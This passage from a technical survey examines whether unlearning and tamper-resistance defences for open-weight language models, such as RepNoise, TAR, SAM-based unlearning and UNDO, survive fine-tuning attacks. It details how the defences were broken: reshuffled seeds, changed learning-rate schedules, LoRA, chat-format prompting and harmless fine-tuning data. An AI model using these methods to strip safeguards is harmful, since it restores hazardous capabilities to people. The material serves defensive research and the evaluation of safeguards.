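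Other variations gave inconsistent results. On biology, leaving the average activation out of the removed set raised accuracy after fine-tuning to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU. On cybersecurity, replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation, a weight-space technique that does not use principal components, lowered it to 28.5%.

Sondej and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that location matters. They restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in lower-variance bands suppressed more before the fine-tuning attack, and the attack recovered less of what they had suppressed. For animal abuse on Qwen3.5-9B, however, updates in higher-variance bands suppressed more at first but were less durable.

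Sondej and Yang propose a simpler rule, that unlearning lasts only if it does almost no damage. They split each of 50 runs at the point where loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually reversed the unlearning done after that point but not the unlearning done before it. But they chose the threshold by trial and error, and all 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one subject.

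A run by Xiao and colleagues casts doubt on the rule. They used MLP breaking and CIR, and stopped when loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.01%. Fine-tuning then raised cybersecurity accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9%. Loss on retain text might have risen more, but low damage by the usual measure did not guarantee that the unlearning would last.

It is also unclear whether these edits prevent recovery or only slow it down. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared a newer selective method, LOCUS, with others after bringing all the models to about 40% accuracy on WMDP. The LOCUS model recovered more slowly, but its accuracy still rose substantially with more training. Recovery did level off in the attacks on CIR and RepSelect, but this shows only how much a few hundred related sentences could restore, and an attacker may have far more text.

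The online post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* expresses doubt that unlearning after training can be made robust. It draws on the experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a bilingual model quickly relearned Korean even though its outputs had matched those of a model never trained on Korean. Sondej and colleagues present RepSelect as evidence against that view. The two results concern different edits, since matching another model's outputs doesn't restrict which weights change.

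The unlearning targets also differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues tried to remove a language, while the biology tests of CIR and RepSelect covered fewer than 200 questions. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and the existing text collections for this purpose contain mostly harmless material.

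## Defences trained to survive fine-tuning

CIR and RepSelect try to make unlearning last by choosing which directions in the weights to change. Two other methods train for resistance to fine-tuning more directly. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) trains a model until its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which leaves little for an attacker to recover by fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Both papers reported large gains in resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested the released models and found that small changes to the attacks often defeated the safeguards.

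### Representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise) trains on pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and the other a refusal. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{stability}} + a\,L_{\text{noise}} - b\,\log L_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary training loss on the refusals. The ascent term applies gradient ascent to the harmful answers, and its logarithm keeps it from dominating the other two terms. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful answers are from random vectors with normally distributed entries. The noise and ascent terms skip the words of the question, because the model must understand a harmful question to refuse it. The weights a and b are fixed.

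RepNoise applies its noise target at every layer, whereas RMU has a target at only one. RepNoise compares the output of each MLP, before the model adds it to the residual stream, with a fresh sample of noise. It also computes the ascent loss at every layer by feeding that layer's activations into the part of the model that normally turns the last layer's activations into word probabilities.

The defence seems to depend on training the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten or so of the model's 32 layers during defence training, the defence gave no protection, but freezing the last dozen made almost no difference.

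The argument for noise comes from information theory. Let X be the text a model reads, Z its representations of that text and Y its output. The model can use the text only through its representations, so

$$I(X;Y)\;\le\;I(X;Z)$$

where I is mutual information. If Z were the same noise whatever the text said, I(X;Z) would be zero and the output could not depend on the text either. Rosati and colleagues also argue that lowering I(X;Z) makes it less likely that fine-tuning will reach a harmful set of weights. Their derivation leaves out a term for how gradients spread or converge along the way, although they accept that it may play a major role.

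The loss also does not fully match the argument for it, because a low value of the noise term does not prove that the information is gone. In practice, this term compares a batch of representations with a batch of random vectors. A batch can look like noise while each vector in it still depends entirely on the text, just as an encrypted message looks random but carries its whole content.

### What RepNoise withstood

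The main tests attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from a collection called BeaverTails. Each attack passed once through the data, at one of three learning rates (the step size η). A classifier then scored the model's answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers:

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, highest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
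|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability terms | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Additional refusal training did not help, and the output-level losses helped only against the weaker attacks. Removing either the noise term or the ascent term from RepNoise allowed the strongest attack to raise the score above 0.7.

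None of the model's scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by more than two points. The model could also still learn harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data, as well as the original could. But it fully answered 71% of harmless questions that look dangerous, down from 88%, mostly because it partly refused more of them.

Rosati and colleagues themselves found several ways to defeat the defence. Fine-tuning succeeded with a learning rate nearly four times the highest in the table, or with a second pass through the 10,000 examples at the table's highest rate. The defence also depended on the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. With a different seed, the strongest attack in the table raised the score to 0.75 instead of about 0.12. Doubling the learning rate of the defence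 training had much the same effect.

The defence also worked only against attacks that used data similar to the defender's. It protected against categories of harm left out of its training, as long as the attacker's examples also came from BeaverTails. An attack with 100 BeaverTails examples left the score at 0.06, but the same attack with 100 examples from another collection, HEx-PHI, raised it to 0.74. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence training lowered this to 0.01, but defenders can rarely expect to have examples so close to an attacker's.

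### Whether the information went away

Rosati and colleagues describe RepNoise as removing information about harmful text. To test this, they trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether an answer was harmful. The probes were significantly less accurate on an early version of the defended model than on the original. But the main results used a later version that resisted attacks better, and on that version the probes were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than on the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

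If removing this information stopped the attacks, the more resistant model should have lost more of it. The probes are an imperfect test, since recognising a harmful answer takes much less information than writing one, but their results provide little evidence that the final model resisted fine-tuning because the information was missing.

### TAR: practising against simulated attacks

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, starts with a representation-level safeguard. This phase pushes each token's representation in forget-set text towards its own random vector at every layer, while ordinary training on retain text preserves other abilities. The second phase is a weight-space method because it targets how the model responds when someone changes its weights.

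That phase has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model. The outer loop measures how well the attack worked, then changes the model's original weights so that the same attack would work less well.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, the attacker's loss is (θ − 3)², and both sides take gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1. One attack step moves the weight to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76. The defender computes the gradient at 0.6 and uses it to move the original weight in the direction that raises the loss, from 0 to −0.48. An attack step from there moves the weight to 0.216, where the loss is 7.75, so the attacker ends with a higher loss than before the defence.

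The shortcut applies a gradient computed at 0.6 to a weight at 0, which assumes that moving the starting point moves the end point by the same amount. In this example, the end point moves only 0.8 times as far. Over 64 attack steps, the factor would be 0.8⁶⁴, or less than one in a million, so the approximation can evidently be crude. TAR uses it because differentiating through a whole attack on billions of weights would be impractical.

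In the full method, each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, and the defender measures its success at several points along the way. If θ′ stands for the weights at these points, the outer update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\overline{\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')}+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right)$$

where the bar means an average over the points. The retain loss combines ordinary training on retain text with a penalty for moving its hidden representations. The two λs set the balance between durability and other abilities.

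The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, was crucial. When L_TR was the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, the attacker's loss jumped at the first step but quickly fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding high *entropy*, which means spreading probability evenly over all possible next tokens. By the end of training, this kept the simulated attacker's loss high for all 64 steps.

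The protection could extend well beyond 64 steps. In one 1,000-step test, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% for the correct next token. Simulating longer attacks during training made the loss plateau at a higher level and for longer, but required more computation. The main biology model took 750 outer steps, or about 48,000 simulated attack steps, on eight data-centre GPUs, whereas Zou and colleagues installed a circuit breaker in 150 steps.

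### The 26 attacks on TAR

In the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues test the biology safeguard with 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, repeated with three random seeds. The attacks differ in learning rate, batch size, optimisation algorithm and training text, but 20 of the 26 use the same collection of biology text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, in per cent:

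| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU, other subjects | WMDP biology, before attack | WMDP biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Full TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

After the attacks, the TAR model had regained an average of 22% of the original model's margin above chance. The middle rows show what each phase contributes. Like RMU and rerouting, the representation-level safeguard lowered the score before an attack but gave little protection afterwards. Nearly all the durability came from the simulated attacks.

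TAR's results were much weaker when the aim was to preserve refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models for ten passes through 541 examples of compliance, using five variants of the attack. The refusal-trained Llama-3 then complied with 72.5% of harmful requests on average, and its TAR version with 63.9%. The circuit-broken Llama-3 went from 1.4% to 84.8%, ending up more compliant than the model without a circuit breaker. TAR also raised compliance before any attack, from 14.7% to 31.4%.

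TAR's biology safeguard was most clearly vulnerable to LoRA. It did not withstand either of the two LoRA attacks, and all six simulated attackers used in training had updated every weight. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding simulated LoRA attacks to the training would fix this. They had already used this approach against an attack that alternated between retain and forget text, and training on a version of it lowered WMDP accuracy after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that a developer can patch a known weakness, but an attacker can choose a method after the model is public.

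They also found that whenever TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too. This is no problem for the defender when an attacker ends up with the damaged model, but a customer whose harmless training data happened to include some forget-set material could ruin the model by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning on economics text raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and WMDP accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

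### What changed in the retests

Qi and colleagues mostly tested each defence against the kinds of attack it was meant to withstand. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code used a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. The published scores fell within the range of results from five shuffled runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

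The same happened with TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two particular attacks failed completely and that another raised WMDP accuracy to about 45%. These figures were reproducible, but when Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%. An attacker could therefore get higher accuracy than the published figures by repeating the same attack.

Both defences had been tested with custom training programs. The attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used standard program, and a model defended with RepNoise was then no better protected than the undefended Llama-2. This may be partly due to an error in the original RepNoise code, which also trained the attacker's model to predict the padding tokens that fill out short examples. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used for the defence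 and the attacks, although Rosati and colleagues describe their test questions as unseen.

Qi and colleagues also made attacks on TAR more effective by changing only how the learning rate varied over the run. The original attacks often began with extremely large gradients, which made the loss spike. The researchers suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model, and that this instability accounted for part of TAR's apparent protection. With the new schedule, the spike mostly disappeared and the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time, with no extra computation.

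The first released TAR model scored close to 25% on WMDP questions in the usual format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and read the written answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version of the model, released while they were working, did not have this flaw.

The defences also failed against data meant to be unrelated to what they suppressed. Fine-tuning a model defended with RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its compliance with harmful requests. One of the two sets tested gave the model an obedient persona, which might itself teach compliance, but the other consisted of ordinary instructions. Rosati and colleagues had counted RepNoise as a success in an earlier test on ordinary instruction data, although the defended model's harmfulness rose from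 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, compared with a rise from 1.02 to 1.68 without the defence.

Fine-tuning a TAR model on the biology retain set recovered most of its WMDP score. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model still had the knowledge. The evidence is not conclusive, because a language model had sorted the retain set's text only by whether it concerned cell biology, so some of the 42,000 passages may contain facts that WMDP tests. Still, TAR's training was meant to keep the model from recovering those facts even when an attacker supplied them.

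### How the TAR results were revised

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed both main criticisms of TAR and traced them to errors. A library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders the model had already encountered during defence training. The conversational part of the retain set had also contained much forget-set material. Removing this material and retraining the models closed the gap that the change in question format had exposed.

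With the seeds corrected, they too found that protection varied from run to run at 1,000 steps. It was consistent for nearly all attacks up to 500 steps, and they now report results at that length. The first version of the paper mostly used attacks of 1,000 steps, and some of 5,000. The new claim is more accurate but much weaker, since an attacker who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000. The 26 attacks also don't include the learning-rate schedule that worked most reliably for Qi and colleagues, so even the 500-step result may not hold against it.

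TAR's durability also had a higher price than the MMLU scores suggested. Qi and colleagues ran more tests on the second released model. The figures are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
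| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

On several of these tests, the model often wrote nonsense. MMLU largely misses this damage, but GSM8K can expose it because the model must write out a solution. The model also garbled its answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" and complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to biology. Che and colleagues likewise found that models trained with TAR resisted tampering but conversed poorly.

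### What a claim of durability must state

A claim about a language model's defences can be limited and still be useful, provided it specifies the attacker and the test conditions. Qi and colleagues compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes. No safe keeps out every burglar forever, but the rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Any claim that a defence resists fine-tuning needs to specify what the attacker is allowed to do. TAR resisted some attacks that updated every weight but did not resist LoRA fine-tuning, so "resists fine-tuning" is too broad. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning can also remain vulnerable to tampering that involves no training. A developer could, for example, claim only that customers who fine-tune the model on harmless data will not accidentally remove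 the safeguard. The economics test is some evidence for this narrower claim, but one subject is not enough to establish it.

Comparing defences across papers requires comparable attack budgets. A 500-step attack on TAR with 64 passages per step processes 32,000 passages, while the largest main attack on RepNoise used 10,000 examples. Total computation is a better measure than the number of passages or examples. By Qi and colleagues' estimates, a typical 1,000-step attack on TAR took about ten times as much computation as the 10,000-example attack on RepNoise. Even the 1,000-step attack would be cheap by Casper and colleagues' estimate.

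A wide search for a good attack matters more than the number of attacks tested. Twenty variations on one data set may all fail for the same reason, such as unstable early training steps, in which case they add little evidence. Tests should include attacks designed around how the defence works, and report the worst result as well as the average. Suppose 24 of 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and the other two restore it to 70%. The average of 28.5% makes the defence look successful, but an attacker needs only one of the two attacks that worked.

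The same applies to repeated runs. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack succeeds on 30% of runs (p = 0.3), a developer who tests it once will probably see the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of breaking the defence. Even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. A developer therefore needs many runs to rule out even a fairly unreliable attack, and should also repeat the defence training with different seeds, because RepNoise's protection varied with the training seed.

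Finally, the developer must report how the defence affected the rest of the model, using the same version that was attacked. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ_TR from 1 to 4, the average WMDP score after attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, showing greater durability, but the MMLU score also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Quoting the better figure from each setting would combine results that no single model achieved. The team also adapted SOPHON, a defence for image models, to Llama-3. The resulting model scored only 28.3% on hazardous biology after attacks, a better result than TAR's, but its MMLU score was 27.2% even before any attack.

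## Constraining where the weights end up

TAR's simulated attacks require a lot of computation and substantially reduce the model's general ability. Other weight-space methods use little or no simulation and are based on the idea that whether an edit lasts depends on where it leaves the weights. A developer can then judge the edit by how far the weights have moved and how the loss changes between and around the original and edited models in weight space.

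### Distance, barriers and sharpness

L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two models, treating each as a point with one coordinate per weight. If θ_o stands for the original weights and θ_u for the unlearned ones, it is

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{o,i})^2}$$

*Linear mode connectivity* concerns the loss along the line between the two models. Each point on the line is a blend of their weights,

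$$\theta(m)=(1-m)\,\theta_o+m\,\theta_u$$

with m running from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the models are linearly connected. If it rises in between, a *barrier* separates them. *Sharpness* concerns the neighbourhood of a single model. It is the largest rise in loss that any weight change of length ρ or less can cause.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss on the retain set is (x² − 1)² + y². This loss is zero at (1, 0) and at (−1, 0). The original model sits at (1, 0) and knows the forget set, while a model at (−1, 0) does equally well on the retain set but has never learned the forget set. Fine-tuning on the retain set moves the weights downhill from wherever unlearning left them:

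| Unlearned model | Distance from the original | Retain loss | Retain loss halfway to the original | Where fine-tuning leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Back to (1, 0) |
| (1, 1.92) | 1.92 | 3.69 | 0.92 | Back to (1, 0) |
| (−0.9, 0.3) | 1.92 | 0.13 | 1.02 | On to (−1, 0) |

The model at (1, 1.92) has moved as far from the original weights as the one at (−0.9, 0.3), but no barrier separates it from those weights, so fine-tuning returns it to them. It has also lost most of its ability on the retain set. A large distance can therefore result from either a lasting edit or damage to the model.

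On the same surface, a step of 0.1 from (1, 0) raises the loss to 0.01 along y and to 0.044 along x, so the sharpness for ρ = 0.1 is about 0.044. If the forget loss is sharp around the unlearned model, a small change to the weights can undo the unlearning.

### Image classifiers with a known right answer

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested these ideas on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Retraining gave them a model that had never seen the forget set, a control that experiments on hazardous knowledge usually lack.

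Siddiqui and colleagues used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, for most of their experiments. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so its accuracy wouldn't show whether it had forgotten the picture. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for ten passes over the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures added, and measured its accuracy on the remaining forgotten pictures.

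The model retrained without the forget set recognised just under half of these pictures, and fine-tuning on the retain set barely changed that. Models unlearned with circuit breakers also started near 50%, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised them to nearly 100%. The same happened with SCRUB, an output-level method, and with training on random labels. The models cannot have learned the answers from the retain pictures, since fine-tuning on those pictures barely helped the retrained model. The experiment is some of the clearest evidence that a representation-level edit can leave the knowledge it targets in the weights.

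Siddiqui and colleagues then compared the weights. The three methods that failed had moved the model only a short distance, and methods that moved it further generally resisted better. The results for connectivity were similar. A barrier separated the retrained model from the original, even though both started from the same random weights, but no barrier separated the SCRUB model from the original. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than connectivity did.

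### Pushing the model away

These findings suggested three new methods. Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network of 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Distance regularisation has no noise and rewards distance directly:

$$L=L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert_2$$

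where λ sets the strength of the push. Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to build a barrier instead. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights while lowering the retain loss at the current weights.

Weight distortion and distance regularisation resisted relearning much better than any earlier method in the comparison. The connectivity method did less well. It built a higher barrier than the others but left the model fairly close to the original, which is one reason to think distance is a better guide to resistance than connectivity here. Adding either distance regularisation or the connectivity method as an extra training phase also made a circuit-broken classifier more resistant, but adding TAR did not.

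Weight distortion and distance regularisation do not train on the forget set. They disturb everything the model has learned, and training on retain data repairs only what those data cover. This works when the retain set contains almost everything the model should keep, as it did here, with 49,500 of the 50,000 training pictures. The equivalent for a language model would be a large part of its pretraining text. Siddiqui and colleagues also ran every method for 100 passes over the data, a third of the 300 used to train the original model, although their own methods were already ahead after one pass.

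The methods that resisted the attacks best had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. The pattern held for ResNet-34, for the 100-class version of the data and for a set of higher-resolution images, but all the models were small image classifiers made to forget particular examples. The main attacks also used a single small learning rate. An attacker would try several, and a larger one could move the weights further.

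### Distance in language models

Chen and colleagues measured the same distance in language models and found it a poor guide. These are their averages for Llama-3.2-3B, trained to forget invented authors from TOFU and then fine-tuned on both retain and forget text. The score measures how readily the model reproduces the forgotten answers:

| Method | Distance from the original | Score after unlearning | Score after fine-tuning |
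|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.187 | 0.443 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 182.2 | 0.068 | 0.147 |

RMU and NPO moved the model almost equally far, but RMU's score rose by 0.70 and NPO's by 0.20. Selective pruning, which removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, moved the model more than a hundred times as far as NPO but lost more of its effect than NPO did. The rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.56 in the 1-billion-parameter model and −0.17 in the 3-billion-parameter one. A strong inverse relationship would give a value close to −1. Without the models from Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlation at the larger size was +0.13, so greater distance was associated with slightly more recovery.

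Chen and colleagues did not test distance regularisation, so these results do not refute it. Their models had moved as a side effect of some other objective, and none had gone through the long repair on retain data that Siddiqui and colleagues used. The results do show that a developer cannot certify a language model by measuring how far its weights have moved. In one test, random noise moved the weights furthest but destroyed the model. Some rescalings of the weights also change the distance without changing any output.

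Barriers are also hard to interpret. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined paths between pairs of separately unlearned models. For two methods used on image classifiers, curved paths kept performance roughly steady where straight ones did not. A barrier on the straight line therefore does not prove that two models lie in separate valleys, and fine-tuning need not follow a straight line. However, the study did not examine paths between an unlearned model and its original, so it does not show how an attacker would get back to the original.

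### Flattening the forget loss

A developer can also leave the distance alone and try to make the unlearning insensitive to small weight changes. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models perform well on new data. They state the problem as a contest between a defender who chooses the weights θ and an attacker who may add any small change δ:

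$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right]$$

This is the form of latent adversarial training, with the perturbation moved from the activations to the weights, where a fine-tuning attack acts.

Finding the worst change exactly would be too expensive, so the method treats the forget loss as a straight slope over the short distance ρ. The worst change then points directly uphill:

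$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.01, δ is (0.006, 0.008). The algorithm adds δ to the weights, computes the forget gradient at the shifted point, and applies that gradient to the unshifted weights together with the ordinary retain gradient. Each training step therefore needs three gradient computations, compared with two for ordinary unlearning and far more for TAR.

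The same approximation shows what the training rewards. To first order, the inner maximum is

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert_2$$

so the model must have a low forget loss and also a gentle slope around it. An attacker who tries to reverse the forget loss then has a weaker gradient to follow at the start. Real attackers usually minimise the ordinary training loss on relevant text, which is a different function. They can also move the weights much further than 0.01, so the defence depends on the flat region extending well beyond the distance used in training.

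Fan and colleagues tested SAM with three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on small random samples of the biology forget set and averaged over five draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with every column but the first showing WMDP biology:

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After 20 examples | After 60 examples | After 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
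| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

SAM helped all three methods, but much less when the attacker had more examples. With gradient difference, it lowered the score after fine-tuning by 20 points when the attacker used 20 examples and by 8 points when the attacker used 60. NPO with SAM resisted fine-tuning best, but 60 examples still restored most of the lost accuracy.

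RMU gained only three to five points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU editing only three layers, while an attacker can change all 32. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 during training made the model more resistant than perturbing only the edited layers, which supports their explanation. But the comparison between methods is uneven. The original Zephyr scored 58% on MMLU, and the NPO and gradient-difference models had lost 12 to 16 points from that score, while the RMU models had lost about one.

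Other ways of smoothing the loss also helped NPO, including averaging over random weight noise, penalising steep gradients or curvature, and averaging the weights from several points in training. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, these versions scored between 31% and 39%, compared with 30% for SAM and 43% for plain NPO. With 60 examples, they all scored between 57% and 60%, so most of the protection had gone. On passages from the Harry Potter books, a perturbation size (ρ) of 0.001 gave little protection, while 0.1 lowered a score for retained knowledge from 35 to 24.

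Sondej and colleagues later found no benefit from adding SAM to NPO when they tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, under the same limit on disturbance as in their RepSelect tests. After fine-tuning, the average answer probability was 15.6%, no better than the 14.8% for plain NPO and close to the 16.8% for a model with no unlearning. A perturbation ten times as large also gave 15.6%.

Several differences could explain the conflict. The attack in the later test ran for ten passes over nearly 300 sentences, far more training than the attacks on Zephyr. Sondej and colleagues also used settings tuned for plain NPO. Most importantly, at this limit NPO had barely suppressed the answers before the attack, so SAM had little suppression to protect. A developer may therefore have to accept a large loss of general ability to get the gains seen on Zephyr.

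### Distilling into a partly randomised copy

Weight distortion damages a model, then repairs it with retain data. Lee and colleagues do something similar with language models, but they repair the damaged model by training it to match an unlearned one. In their bilingual experiment, a randomly initialised student did not acquire the hidden Korean ability, but such a student has to relearn everything else too, so their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), only partly randomises the student.

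It begins with ordinary unlearning, which produces a teacher that no longer shows the unwanted ability but may still contain it. The student starts as a perturbed copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights like those used to initialize a model, α sets how much of the teacher to discard, and β scales the noise. If a teacher weight is 0.5 and the random draw is 0.3, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the student's weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.218. At these settings, the perturbation mostly shrinks the teacher's weights and adds a little noise.

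Training then moves the student's output probabilities towards the teacher's. It stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retain text, or after one pass through the pretraining data. This pushes the student to rebuild what the teacher uses to produce its outputs, but not knowledge that those outputs never reveal. The initial unlearning still has to be thorough, because the student can learn anything that the teacher's outputs do reveal.

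Lee and colleagues score the result against a model trained from scratch on filtered data. If P is performance on the unwanted task after a relearning attack, robustness is

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

If the attack brings the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered model to 40% and the UNDO model to 50%, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means distillation was as durable as never training on the data.

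Larger values of α made the student more robust but required more training to repair it. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model on small-scale language and arithmetic tasks using 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining, which is still far more than the 150 steps of a circuit breaker. Sondej and colleagues estimate that distilling into a fresh model takes computation on the order of pretraining. The method makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, since the main extra work is then applying unlearning to the teacher.

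### Measuring how slowly the knowledge returns

Comparing scores after a fixed number of attack steps can hide large differences in speed. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error over the whole attack:

$$\text{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[E(t)-E^*\right]$$

E(t) is the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning, and E* is its error once it has relearned the set completely. Suppose two models start with an error 0.6 above E*. Over the next three steps, the gap falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for the first model, and to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the second. Including the starting gap, the totals are 1.0 and 1.8. The second model's total is higher because it relearns more slowly, a difference that a test before the attack would miss. General damage to a model can also slow relearning and raise the total, so the model's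 other abilities need a separate check.

Tran and Woo also derive an upper limit for attacks by plain gradient descent:

$$\text{RCD}\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(L_u-L^*\right)$$

L_u is the forget-set loss after unlearning, and L* is the lowest possible loss. The fraction is the *condition number*, the loss's largest curvature divided by its smallest. In the two-weight example, the curvatures at (1, 0) are 8 along x and 2 along y, so the condition number is 4. A high condition number slows gradient descent because the steep direction limits the safe step size, so progress along the shallow direction takes many steps.

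The derivation assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Raising an upper limit also allows slow relearning but does not guarantee it. Tran and Woo build on the derivation with a method that trains on the retain set and, at every step, shrinks the old weights and adds a little fresh random noise. Their full version adds gradient ascent on the forget set.

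The method worked as intended on image classifiers. After unlearning a random 30% of the training pictures in Tiny ImageNet, the noise version differed from a retrained model by an average of 0.024 across measures of accuracy and privacy, compared with 0.050 for the best competing method. It also relearned the pictures more slowly than most of the other methods.

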